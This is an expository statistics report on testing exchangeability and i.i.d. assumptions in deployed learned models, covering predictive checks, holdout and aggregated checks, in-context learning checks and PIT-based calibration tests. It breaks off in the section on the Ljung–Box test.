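# Detecting broken exchangeability and i.i.d. assumptions in deployed learned models

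## What independence and exchangeability mean, and where learned models rely on them

A learned model is a prediction rule that a computer fits to past cases, such as a spam filter fitted to labelled emails or a program that estimates a borrower's chance of default from old loans. Its developers fit it on one set of cases, measure its accuracy on a second, and then use it on new cases. To infer its accuracy on the new cases from its accuracy on the second set, they usually assume that all the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every case comes from the same probability distribution and no case carries information about another. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, call this the standard assumption of mainstream machine learning.

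The i.i.d. assumption often fails after deployment. Customers change, sensors age, and one event can produce hundreds of similar cases. The predictions still have the same format and stated confidence, so somebody has to look for the failure. Most statistical checks for it test exchangeability, a slightly weaker property than i.i.d.

### The two assumptions

Under the i.i.d. assumption the probability of a whole dataset is a product with one factor for each case:

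$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_1)\,p(z_2)\cdots p(z_n).$$

Each $z_i$ is a case, usually an input $x_i$ together with its label $y_i$, the outcome that the model has to predict. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when its members change places, so that for every reordering $\sigma$

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because its joint probability is a product, which does not depend on the order of its factors. But an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. For example, draws without replacement from an urn of five red and five blue balls are exchangeable. Red then blue has probability 5/10 × 5/9, and so does blue then red. Each draw, considered alone, is red with probability 1/2, but the draws are not independent, since after one red ball the chance that the next is red falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

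Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first toss gives heads with probability 0.5. A head makes the 80% bias more likely, which raises the probability of a second head to 0.68. The tosses are exchangeable because heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, 0.16. They are independent only for someone who already knows the bias.

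Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an equivalent description of exchangeability that is more useful for testing. Given the values that occurred, but not their positions, every order is equally likely. As Vovk and colleagues point out, randomly permuting a dataset therefore makes it exchangeable without making it i.i.d. If a developer shuffles two years of records before splitting them into training and test halves, the halves will resemble each other even if the original records contained a trend, but the trend will still affect next month's cases.

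### De Finetti's theorem

The coin of unknown bias is a more general example than it looks. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary outcomes is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. It behaves as if someone had first picked a bias $\theta$ at random and then tossed a coin with that bias for ever. If $s$ of the first $n$ outcomes are ones, then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,\pi(d\theta),$$

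where $\pi$ is the distribution of the bias. McGill University's *Bayesian Modelling with the Binomial Model* starts Bayesian inference from this formula, with $\pi$ as the prior, the distribution that expresses what the statistician believes about $\theta$ before the data come in. The outcomes enter the formula only through their number and their sum. Their order has dropped out.

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue without end. If an urn holds one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and both are drawn, the two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. To match them, a mixture of coins would have to give probability zero to a pair of ones, which requires $\theta$ to be 0 with certainty, and to a pair of zeros, which requires $\theta$ to be 1 with certainty. No $\pi$ can do both. More generally, the covariance of any two outcomes in a mixture equals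 the variance of $\theta$, so it cannot be negative, whereas draws without replacement are negatively correlated. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980, as Angelopoulos and colleagues recount, that a mixture of i.i.d. distributions approximates the true distribution when the observed cases are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence.

For a stream of deployment data with no natural end, exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption are almost indistinguishable, though Vovk and colleagues stress that the difference is essential for finite sequences. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from several with different biases and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable but not independent, yet data from that one coin can't reveal that another might have been picked. In practice, testers therefore test the i.i.d. assumption by testing exchangeability. If the order of the cases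 carries information, both assumptions are false, but independence may still fail when the order carries none.

### Where the assumption enters a learned system

The most familiar use of exchangeability is in estimating accuracy from held-out data, the labelled cases that developers kept back from training. If a model gets 8% of them wrong, the developers forecast an 8% error rate in use. The forecast is right on average if a new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, because it could then just as well have been one of them. Vovk and colleagues give an example where exchangeability fails. They trained several standard algorithms on 3,299 white wines to predict a quality score. The best models missed the score by about 0.45 on average on 1,599 other white wines, but their errors were significantly larger on 1,599 red wines.

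Exchangeability alone does not justify the usual error bars. The usual standard error for an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, assumes the cases are independent so that their variances can be added. For 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, it is 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±1.9 points. But if the 1,000 cases are really 100 cases with ten copies of each, the effective sample size (the number of independent cases that would carry as much information) is 100, and the interval should be about ±5.9 points. Shuffling the copies would make the dataset exchangeable, but the ±1.9-point interval would still be too narrow.

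Conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's point prediction into an interval with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value, relies directly on exchangeability. In the split version, the developer sets aside $m$ calibration cases not used in training and computes a score for each, such as the absolute error $|y-\hat f(x)|$. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the interval for a new case is $\hat f(x)\pm\hat q$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so the interval contains the true value with probability 90%.

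Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this coverage guarantee holds for any model, however badly it fits, and for any sample size. But the proof requires the ranks to be equally likely. If errors grow after deployment, new cases fall in the top ranks more often, and coverage drops below 90% while the intervals stay the same width. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Guaranteeing coverage with high probability for one particular calibration set requires i.i.d. data, because under exchangeability alone the sample quantiles may not settle near the true ones.

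In large language models, the assumption can enter through in-context learning, where the user supplies solved examples in the prompt and the model predicts the next answer from them without any change to its parameters. Many researchers have proposed that this is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the proposal using the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy on exchangeable data. The current prediction must equal the average of the predictions after one more example, weighted by the learner's current probabilities for that example. The coin of unknown bias satisfies this property because the chance of heads is 0.5 now, 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, and the last two average to 0.5. Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments and reject the Bayesian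 hypothesis. Their evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, but it shows that putting exchangeable examples in a prompt does not guarantee predictions consistent with exchangeability.

### How the assumption fails

Distribution shift occurs when deployment data and reference data have different distributions. The reference data is a sample that represents the conditions under which the developers validated the model. The joint distribution of input and label factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and shifts are commonly named according to which of these factors changes.

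Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs. Suppose a speech recogniser trained on adults is deployed in primary schools, where the voices are higher. The correct transcript of any given recording stays the same, but the training data contained few recordings like these.

Label shift is a change in $p(y)$. Suppose the share of flu among patients who come to a clinic with a cough rises from 5% in summer to 30% in January, while flu itself looks the same. If a diagnostic model flags 80% of the flu patients and 10% of the others, the share of flagged patients who have flu rises from about 30% to about 77%. A predicted probability of flu that was accurate in July is therefore far too low in January. The categories of shift overlap, since the change in $p(y)$ alone has also changed $p(y\mid x)$.

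Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of labels given inputs. Suppose a model predicts house prices from size, age and location, and then interest rates rise sharply and the same houses sell for a fifth less. The inputs look the same as before, so a check that examines only inputs can't detect the shift.

Shifts can also be gradual. If a factory scale's readings creep up by a gram a month, no week differs noticeably from the week before. A team that only compares each week with the previous one may never raise an alarm, even though the readings drift by about 11 grams between January and December.

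The assumption can also fail while the distribution of a single case stays the same. Serial dependence means that cases close together in time resemble each other. For example, a model of hourly electricity demand that predicts too low at two o'clock on a hot afternoon will probably predict too low again at three. Clusters and duplicates are cases that share a cause. One network outage sends 400 nearly identical complaints to a program that sorts support tickets, and the program gets almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong. A test of order can detect this cluster if the complaints arrive together, but not if the log is randomly ordered, because the log is then exchangeable.

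Feedback is harder to handle, because decisions based on the model alter the data. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans sees repayment records only for the applicants it accepts. If the model wrongly rates some applicants as bad risks, next year's training data will not contain the repayments that would have revealed the error.

For all of these failures, it matters which sequence the tester examines. In the wine experiment of Vovk and colleagues, the calibration wines are white and the test wines are all red. The red wines are in random order, so they are exchangeable among themselves, and the break appears only when the tester puts the white wines before them in the sequence. Likewise, if a model is used on the wrong population from the first day, the deployment log alone can show no sign of the problem.

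### Null hypothesis, p-value, false-alarm rate and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester tries to discredit. In this report, that claim is usually that the cases are i.i.d. or exchangeable. The tester chooses a number to compute from the data, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing*, an online chapter that quotes a 2015 textbook by Kruschke, gives the example of flipping a coin and rejecting the hypothesis that it is fair if far more or far fewer than half of the flips are heads.

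Suppose a model's error rate was 10% in validation, and it gets 16 of its first 100 deployed cases wrong. If errors were still i.i.d. with a rate of 10%, the probability of 16 or more errors in 100 cases would be 0.04. This p-value is not the probability that the error rate is still 10%, which also depends on how likely a change was beforehand.

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test signals a violation when there is none. Angelopoulos and colleagues call a p-value valid if $P(p\le\tau)\le\tau$ for every threshold $\tau$ and every distribution under the null hypothesis, so a test that raises an alarm when $p\le 0.05$ has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The rate applies to a single test. A team that applies the 16-errors rule to a fresh batch of 100 cases every week has about an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes.

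Power is the probability that a test detects an existing violation, and it depends on the size of the violation. If the true error rate has doubled to 20%, the 16-errors rule raises an alarm with probability 0.87. If the rate has risen only to 12%, the probability is 0.14, so a week without an alarm is little evidence against an increase of that size. For data that arrive one at a time, the related measure is the detection delay, the number of cases between the start of the violation and the alarm. Vovk and colleagues observe that their method controls false alarms automatically, whereas raising an alarm promptly after a change "is often an art".

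More data generally make a test more powerful, but only against violations that affect its test statistic. The 16-errors rule only counts errors, so it can't detect a violation that changes only their timing.

### Twenty outcomes with an ordinary count

A short textbook sequence illustrates the problem:

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Each 1 represents an error by a deployed model and each 0 a correct prediction. There are 7 errors in 20 cases, or 35%, which is unremarkable for a model with a validated error rate of about a third. The order looks more unusual, because the errors form one block of two and one block of five, and the sequence switches between 0 and 1 only 3 times in 19 opportunities.

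The tutorial *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* extends an example of this kind, which it credits to page 147 of a 2013 textbook by Gelman and colleagues. In a basketball version from *Posterior predictive checking*, an online course text, a player makes a long run of shots and then misses a long run. The total is consistent with a player who scores half the time, but the sequence switches between hits and misses only once.

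De Finetti's formula shows why the count alone cannot test exchangeability. For the twenty outcomes, the integrand is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^{13}$ for each of the 77,520 possible arrangements of seven ones. Under exchangeability, all of these arrangements are equally probable, including the observed one and those with the errors evenly scattered. A tester therefore has to choose a feature of the order, such as the number of switches, and check whether the observed value of 3 is unusually low. Predictive checks compare it with values from new sequences simulated from the model, and permutation tests compare it with values from reorderings of the observed sequence.

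## Predictive checks: comparing new data with data simulated from the model

A predictive check uses simulation to estimate how many switches independent errors would produce in twenty outcomes, and so whether three is too few. The tester fits a model to the data, uses it to generate many artificial datasets of the same size, and compares the real dataset with them. If hardly any artificial dataset resembles the real one in some respect, such as the number of switches, at least one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong.

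Irwin Guttman proposed this kind of check in 1967, and Donald Rubin gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to measures of misfit that depend on the model's unknown parameters. They wanted to check complicated models for which no standard test exists.

### The posterior predictive check

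The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the model to the observed data $y$. In Bayesian statistics the result is a posterior distribution $p(\theta\mid y)$, which gives the probability of each value of the parameters $\theta$ in the light of the data.
2. Draw one value of $\theta$ from the posterior and use it to simulate a dataset $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size as $y$. This simulated dataset is a replicate.
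3. Compute a discrepancy function $T$ on the replicate. This is a single number that measures whatever feature the tester is worried about, such as the largest error in the dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the share of replicates for which $T$ is at least as large as it is for the real data.

That share estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

$$p=P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big)=\int P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid\theta\big)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta .$$

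If small values of $T$ are suspicious, the inequality is reversed. Each replicate uses a fresh $\theta$ because the true value is unknown. The tester can compute any number of discrepancy functions on the same replicates.

The tester also has to decide which features of the data stay the same in every replicate. Gelman and colleagues give an example using deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64. Their model assumes that the death rate rises increasingly fast with age, and that the deaths at each age vary independently around that rate. The replicates keep the number of insured people at each age and vary only the deaths. Their discrepancy function sums the squared differences between actual and expected deaths, each divided by its variance. The total for the best-fitting curve was 29.3, and 10% of the replicates had a larger total. When they measured the differences from each simulated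 curve instead, the p-value was 6.3%. They recommend plotting the replicates as well as computing a p-value. In this example, the plot showed that the model fit worst at the older ages.

### The twenty outcomes under two discrepancy functions

In the model being checked against the sequence of 7 errors and 13 correct predictions, each outcome is an error with the same unknown probability $\theta$, independently of the others. A uniform prior, which treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely beforehand, gives a posterior proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^{13}$, with mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.10. To make one replicate, the tester draws a value of $\theta$ from the posterior, say 0.41, and simulates twenty independent outcomes, each with probability 0.41 of being an error.

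Suppose the discrepancy function is the number of errors. The replicates average 7.3 errors, and 58.5% of them contain at least 7, the number in the real sequence. The p-value is therefore 0.585, so the real sequence looks ordinary by this measure.

Now suppose the test statistic is the number of switches between errors and correct predictions. The replicates switch 8.4 times on average, and only 2.9% of them switch 3 times or fewer, so the p-value is 0.029. The model, data and replicates are unchanged, but this time the check casts doubt on independence.

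A discrepancy function can expose broken exchangeability within a sequence only if its value depends on the order of the cases. The count is the same for every ordering, so it could not have done this.

The p-value of 0.029 is also larger than it needs to be. About 85% of it comes from replicates with three or fewer errors, which have few switches because they have few errors. The tester can exclude these by fixing the number of errors in every replicate at the observed number. The p-value then falls to about 0.002, which is also the exact permutation p-value for this sequence.

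The basketball example from *Posterior predictive checking* has a single switch in twenty shots and a p-value of 0.0005. Only about five of the 10,000 replicates had so few switches, so the last digit of the p-value is not reliable. For a p-value near 0.03, a thousand replicates give a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is usually good enough.

A small p-value does not show which assumption failed. The same course text describes a survey in which 21 of 35 students preferred to treat the word "data" as singular. The model's prior for this proportion was narrow, with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.012, so 35 answers barely changed the estimate. Only about 1% of replicates had 21 or fewer such students. The narrow prior is enough to explain the misfit, so the answers may well have been independent.

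### Choosing the discrepancy function

Two discrepancy functions that both depend on order can still give different results. The twenty outcomes contain 5 errors in the first ten cases and 2 in the last ten. A tester concerned about a lasting change in the error rate might use the difference between these counts as the discrepancy. Nearly a quarter of the replicates would show a difference of 3 or more in either direction, so she would find nothing unusual, even though the switch count for the same sequence has a p-value of 0.029.

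A lasting change in the error rate can also show up in the difference between halves but not in the number of switches. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20% halfway through a log of 2,000 cases, and the errors are otherwise independent, the first half will contain about 100 errors and the second about 200. That difference is far outside the range of the replicates. But the log will have about 500 switches, which is well within random variation of the 510 or so expected from independent errors at a constant 15%. A tester can therefore choose the statistic based on the suspected problem, using the number of switches for clusters and the difference between halves for a lasting change.

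If a tester computes twenty discrepancy functions and reports the smallest p-value, a value below 0.05 is unsurprising even if the model is right. The tester should either choose the function before looking at the data or lower the threshold to account for the number of functions tried.

### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting adjusts the model to match the data, so the simulated data resemble the observed data more closely than they would if the model were fitted to other data.

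The number of errors in the twenty outcomes is an extreme case. If there had been 2 errors instead of 7, the posterior would have moved to low values of $\theta$, the replicates would also have contained few errors, and the p-value would have been 0.68. With 18 errors it would have been 0.52, and every count in between gives a p-value between these two, so this check could hardly have failed whatever the model's error rate was. The check on the number of switches is less affected, because fitting $\theta$ to the count ignores the order of the outcomes.

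Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an example with continuous data where the problem is just as bad. The model assumes that the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance, and the discrepancy function is the average. After fitting, the model's estimate of the mean is almost exactly the observed average, so the averages of the replicates fall above and below the observed average about equally often. As the dataset grows, the p-value converges to 0.5, even if the data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that averaging more cases does not make the average more stable. The check only compares the observed average with the model's estimate of the mean, and the two are close whether or not the data are normal.

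A tester might raise an alarm when $p\le0.05$. If the model is right, a valid p-value would fall below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, but one that stays near 0.5 does so much less often. The check is therefore conservative, with a false-alarm rate below the nominal 5%. If the model is wrong, the p-value may still stay near 0.5, so the check has little power.

Statisticians have proposed correcting the p-value by comparing it with the p-values that the same check gives on simulated datasets. Moran and colleagues show that this fixes only the false-alarm rate. In the example of the average, the corrected p-value is uniformly distributed for both normal and Cauchy data, so the check still can't distinguish between them.

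Gelman and colleagues interpret the p-value in a way that does not require it to be uniform. They describe their goal as assessing a model's discrepancies rather than testing whether the model is true. They read the p-value as the probability that, if the experiment were repeated tomorrow with the same unknown $\theta$, the discrepancy would be at least as large as today's. They call it "a useful probability statement (when interpreted correctly)".

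In one of their examples, a linear model with 200 parameters, fitted to 250 observations, leaves a total squared error of 80, where the expected value is 50. This excess of 30 is three standard deviations in the classical test, but only one in the predictive check that measures errors from each drawn $\theta$. Gelman and colleagues argue that the data are reasonably close to what replications would produce, and that the misfit may not harm practical conclusions.

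That position is sensible for an analyst deciding whether a model is good enough for one purpose, but it helps less with monitoring. A team that checks a deployed model every week and acts on every p-value below a threshold needs to know how often it will act on a false alarm, and it can't get that rate from a posterior predictive p-value.

### Holdout predictive checks

The obvious remedy is to test the model on data that it has not seen. In the holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues, the tester splits the data into $y^{\text{obs}}$ and $y^{\text{new}}$, fits the model to $y^{\text{obs}}$ alone, simulates replicates from it, and compares them with $y^{\text{new}}$:

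$$p=P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y^{\text{new}})\mid y^{\text{obs}},y^{\text{new}}\big).$$

In the example of the average, the check now uses the difference between the new average and the old one. If the data are normal, this difference varies exactly as much as the model predicts, and the p-value is uniformly distributed. If the data are Cauchy, the difference doesn't shrink as the samples grow, although the model predicts that it will, so the probability that a two-sided check rejects the model approaches one.

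Moran and colleagues prove that the holdout check's p-value is uniform in large samples when the model is correct, the cases are independent and the discrepancy function is approximately normally distributed. They also compared its power with that of the ordinary posterior predictive check. In one experiment they fitted a factor model, which explains many measured features as linear combinations of a few hidden factors. They fitted it to 1,000 simulated cases in which two of the six features depended nonlinearly on the factors. The ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%. In another experiment they fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. As they increased the number of topics to 1,000, the model began to memorise the articles. The ordinary check's p-value stayed close to 0.5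 throughout, while the holdout check began to reject the model at around 200 topics.

However, the holdout check did not reject the models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues attribute this to vague predictions. A model that is too simple spreads its predictions widely to cover the data, so almost any new dataset falls within the range of its replicates.

The choice of split matters for a deployed model because a random split of the log hides any drift, just as shuffling does. If $y^{\text{obs}}$ is instead the reference data and $y^{\text{new}}$ the cases since deployment, the check tests whether the new cases still look like those used to fit the model. Even a plain count is then informative, because moving cases between the two periods would change it. The check is simpler when the model has fixed parameters and gives a probability for each outcome, because the tester can simulate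 each label directly from the predicted probability without first sampling parameters from a posterior.

Moran and colleagues also note that the holdout check can't use discrepancy functions that depend jointly on all the observations, such as the number of switches in a whole log. But if $y^{\text{new}}$ is an unbroken stretch of the log, the tester can count the switches within it.

We can fit the model to the first ten of the twenty outcomes and test it on the last ten. The first ten contain 5 errors, which gives a posterior proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^5$. The last ten are two errors followed by eight correct predictions, so they have 2 errors and 1 switch. Of the replicates of ten outcomes, 12% have 2 errors or fewer and 4.6% have at most 1 switch. The switch count is again the more unusual of the two. Its p-value is higher than the earlier 0.029, mainly because fitting and testing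 now each use only half of the sequence.

### Aggregated checks for generative models

Some learned models produce whole cases, such as images or market returns, instead of labels. Many of them have latent variables, a small set of hidden numbers $z$ for each case $x$. The standard way to generate a new case is to draw $z$ from a simple prior distribution and then draw $x$ given $z$. The values of $z$ that the model infers from real cases often don't follow that prior, and the generated cases then look unrealistic. Developers therefore often replace the prior with a distribution estimated from the inferred values. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, September 2026) proposes a holdout check for models used this way.

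They divide the data into three parts. The tester fits the model to the training part. From the aggregation part, which contains $N$ cases $x_i$, she estimates the distribution of the hidden numbers as

$$\hat q(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(z\mid x_i).$$

She simulates each case by picking one of the $N$ cases at random, drawing a $z$ that is plausible for it under the model, and generating a new $x$ from that $z$. She builds each replicate from these simulated cases and compares the replicates with the third, held-out part of the data.

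Dutta and Moran tested this on 500 simulated datasets with ten features and two hidden factors. Each dataset had 5,000 cases for training, 5,000 for aggregation and 1,000 for checking, and the discrepancy function was the average of all the features. They compared three ways of making replicates:

| How each hidden $z$ arises | Prior correct | Prior wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the model's prior | p-values approximately uniform | Check almost always fails |
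| Inferred from one particular real case, a different one for each simulated case | p-values not uniform | Check almost always fails |
| Drawn from the aggregated distribution | p-values approximately uniform | p-values approximately uniform |

The failure in the middle row is surprising because the model there is exactly right. Each simulated case stays close to the real case from which it started, so the average of a replicate stays close to the average of those real cases. Similarly, measuring the same thousand people repeatedly gives almost the same average height each time, but this doesn't show how much the average would vary between different groups of a thousand. Picking the starting cases at random for each replicate restores the missing variation.

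In the bottom right entry's experiment, the check passed even though the hidden factors came from two clusters and the model's prior assumed a single bell-shaped distribution. Dutta and Moran intended this, because the check tests the generated data and not the prior. But a pass shows only that the generated data are realistic in the respect that the discrepancy function measures, and is no evidence that the fitted model is correct.

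The proofs of a reliable false-alarm rate require the held-out part to become small relative to both the training and the aggregation parts. Otherwise the held-out sample is large enough to reveal ordinary estimation errors in the fitted model, and the check raises alarms about those. Dutta and Moran also tried the check on variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each case into a few hidden numbers and reconstruct it from them. On simulated data with many extreme values, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1, even with 10,000 training cases and 2,000 held-out ones. For daily stock-index returns and handwritten digits, the p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution when the replicates used the aggregated distribution directly. When Dutta and Moran instead trained a second generative model to imitate that distribution, the p-values for the returns were no longer uniform.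 A team using the check on a neural network therefore has to first measure the check's false-alarm rate on data known to be free of shifts.

For monitoring, the tester should estimate the distribution of hidden numbers from reference-period data. If the tester uses recent deployment data instead, a shift in the inputs will change both the replicates and the held-out cases, and the check may miss the shift.

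The theory covers only discrepancy functions that are averages over cases, $T(X)=\frac1n\sum_i h(x_i)$, which do not depend on the order of the cases. For the stock indices, Dutta and Moran used the share of days on which both indices made an extreme move in the same direction. Extreme days in financial markets tend to cluster, but this share is the same whether they fall in one month or are spread over ten years.

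### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

The check requires draws of $\theta$, but a large language model that learns a task from solved examples in its prompt has no explicit $\theta$ for that task. It only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) replace the draw of $\theta$ with a long run of examples that the model generates.

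The coin of unknown bias shows why this can work. After 7 ones in 20 outcomes, a learner with a uniform prior predicts a one with probability 8/22. Suppose she simulates an outcome with that probability, adds it to the record as if it had happened, and updates her prediction to 9/23 after a one or 8/23 after a zero. If she repeats this for thousands of steps, the share of ones settles at some value, which differs each time she starts again from the original 20 outcomes. The values from many such runs have exactly the posterior distribution of $\theta$, so she can sample from the posterior using only her predictions of the next outcome.

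Jesson and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts. Given $n$ real examples, each consisting of a query and a response, and some held-out test examples, their algorithm repeats the following $M$ times:

1. The model generates further examples one at a time, each conditional on all the earlier ones, until the prompt contains $N$ examples. This completed prompt $x^N$ takes the place of a draw of $\theta$.
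2. With the completed prompt as context, the model independently generates $n$ new examples, which form the replicate.
3. The tester computes the discrepancy function for the replicate and for the real test examples, both under the same completed prompt.

The generative predictive p-value is the share of the $M$ rounds in which the replicate's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the real examples. The discrepancy function measures how improbable the model finds a set of examples,

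$$g(x,x^N)=-\frac1{|x|}\sum_{i}\frac1{\ell_i}\log p(z_i,y_i\mid x^N),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of examples in the set and $\ell_i$ is the length of the $i$-th example in tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. A small p-value means that the real examples surprise the model more than its own inventions do. There is also a cheaper version without step 1, in which the context is always the $n$ real examples.

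Jesson and colleagues prove that the p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value if the completed prompt is infinitely long and the model behaves like a Bayesian learner. They leave the size of the error for finite prompts to later work, but one experiment gives an idea of it. They trained a small model on data from an explicit Bayesian regression, for which they could compute the correct p-values. With 2 generated examples, the model's p-values were close to those from the version that needs less computation, and they moved towards the correct ones as the number of examples increased to 100.

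The language tests used Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, on four tasks. With examples in the prompt, the model performs well on two of them, judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news stories by topic. It does little better than guessing on the other two, deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts contained between 4 and 64 examples, and the algorithm ran 20 rounds with 10 generated examples in each. The tester predicts that the model will fail at a task if the p-value is below a threshold.

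With the full algorithm, these predictions were right more than half of the time at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The lower-compute version also generally beat chance, except with short prompts and low thresholds. In this experiment and two others, on numerical data and small images, the lower-compute version less often rejected a task that the model could do, but more often accepted one that it could not, than the full algorithm did. Jesson and colleagues conclude that the p-value also separates the two kinds of task for Gemma-2 9B, a Google model from 2024.

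Half of the tasks are of each kind, so random guessing would be right about half of the time, and doing better than that is a low standard. With 20 rounds, the p-value is always a multiple of 0.05, so the thresholds "below 0.01" and "below 0.05" both mean that it is exactly zero. The formula averages over the tokens of both the query and the response, so a one-word answer contributes little to it. A small p-value may therefore show that the wording of the medical questions is unfamiliar to the model, not that the model is unable to compare them.

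The method also assumes part of what a test of exchangeability is meant to check. Jesson and colleagues need the model to be exchangeable, at least approximately, because otherwise de Finetti's theorem does not guarantee that there is a $\theta$ for the completed prompt to replace. Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in language models, which is evidence against that assumption.

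The discrepancy function averages over the test examples, so it doesn't depend on their order. If a test set contains fifty film reviews followed by fifty restaurant reviews, the average is the same as if they alternated. The check can therefore detect that the test examples differ from those in the prompt, but not that they depend on one another. A tester who suspects such dependence could record the improbability of each test example, keeping the original order, and count how often the values cross their median. The examples in each replicate are independent given the completed prompt, so the same count on the replicates shows how many crossings to expect when order carries no information.

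## Testing the probabilities a model assigned to what happened

Many deployed models give a probability distribution for each case, such as a forecast that tomorrow's electricity demand will be about 500 megawatts, give or take 50. Once the outcome is known, the tester can find where it falls in that distribution. If the model's probabilities are right, these positions follow a known distribution whatever the individual forecasts were, so the tester needn't simulate replicates or choose a discrepancy function. The method also works for data that are not i.i.d., because the model may give a different distribution for every case. It tests whether the model has accounted for the differences and dependence between cases.

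### PIT values

The position of an outcome in its forecast distribution is its PIT value, short for probability integral transform. If $F_t$ is the model's cumulative distribution function for case $t$ and $y_t$ is the outcome, the PIT value is

$$u_t=F_t(y_t),$$

the probability that the model gave to an outcome of $y_t$ or lower. If the demand forecast is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 50, and demand turns out to be 550, the PIT value is 0.84. If demand really follows the forecast distribution, it stays below the forecast's 84th percentile with probability 84%. The same holds for every other percentile, so the PIT value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

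Discrete outcomes need an extra step. If a model gives a loan a 30% probability of default, the formula can only produce 0.7 for a repayment or 1 for a default. The randomised PIT value spreads each of these over an interval:

$$u_t=(1-v_t)\,F_t(y_t^-)+v_t\,F_t(y_t),$$

where $F_t(y_t^-)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome below $y_t$, and $v_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A repaid loan gets a random value between 0 and 0.7, and a defaulted loan gets one between 0.7 and 1. If the 30% is right, the result is again uniform.

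Suppose each forecast $F_t$ is the true distribution of $y_t$ given all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The PIT values are then independent as well as uniform. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) proved this for continuous outcomes, and *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) proves a version that also covers discrete ones. Each day's forecast is correct given the history, so that day's PIT value is uniform whatever the history was. Knowing the history therefore doesn't help anyone predict the PIT value, which makes it independent of all the earlier ones.

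### Two ways to fail, and a test for each

A histogram of PIT values shows whether the probabilities are right on average. Wu and Griffin (2026) explain in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle, forecasts that are too narrow give a U shape, and biased forecasts give a tilt. For example, if a model's standard deviation is half the true one, about 41% of outcomes fall below its 5th percentile or above its 95th, instead of the expected 10%.

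The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution,

$$D_n=\max_{u}\big|\hat F_n(u)-u\big|,$$

where $\hat F_n(u)$ is the share of the $n$ PIT values that are at most $u$. At the 5% level the test rejects when $D_n$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt n$, or 0.13 for 100 forecasts. The model with half the true standard deviation has a gap of 0.16, so 100 forecasts are just about enough to catch it. The Anderson–Darling test is similar but gives more weight to PIT values near 0 and 1. Both work on a fixed sample, whereas conformal test martingales bet against uniformity as cases arrive.

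The histogram ignores the order of the cases, so the tester also computes the lag correlations $r_k$, the correlations between PIT values $k$ cases apart. If the PIT values are independent, each $r_k$ stays within about $\pm1.96/\sqrt n$ in 95% of samples. The Ljung–Box test combines the first $h$ of them:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

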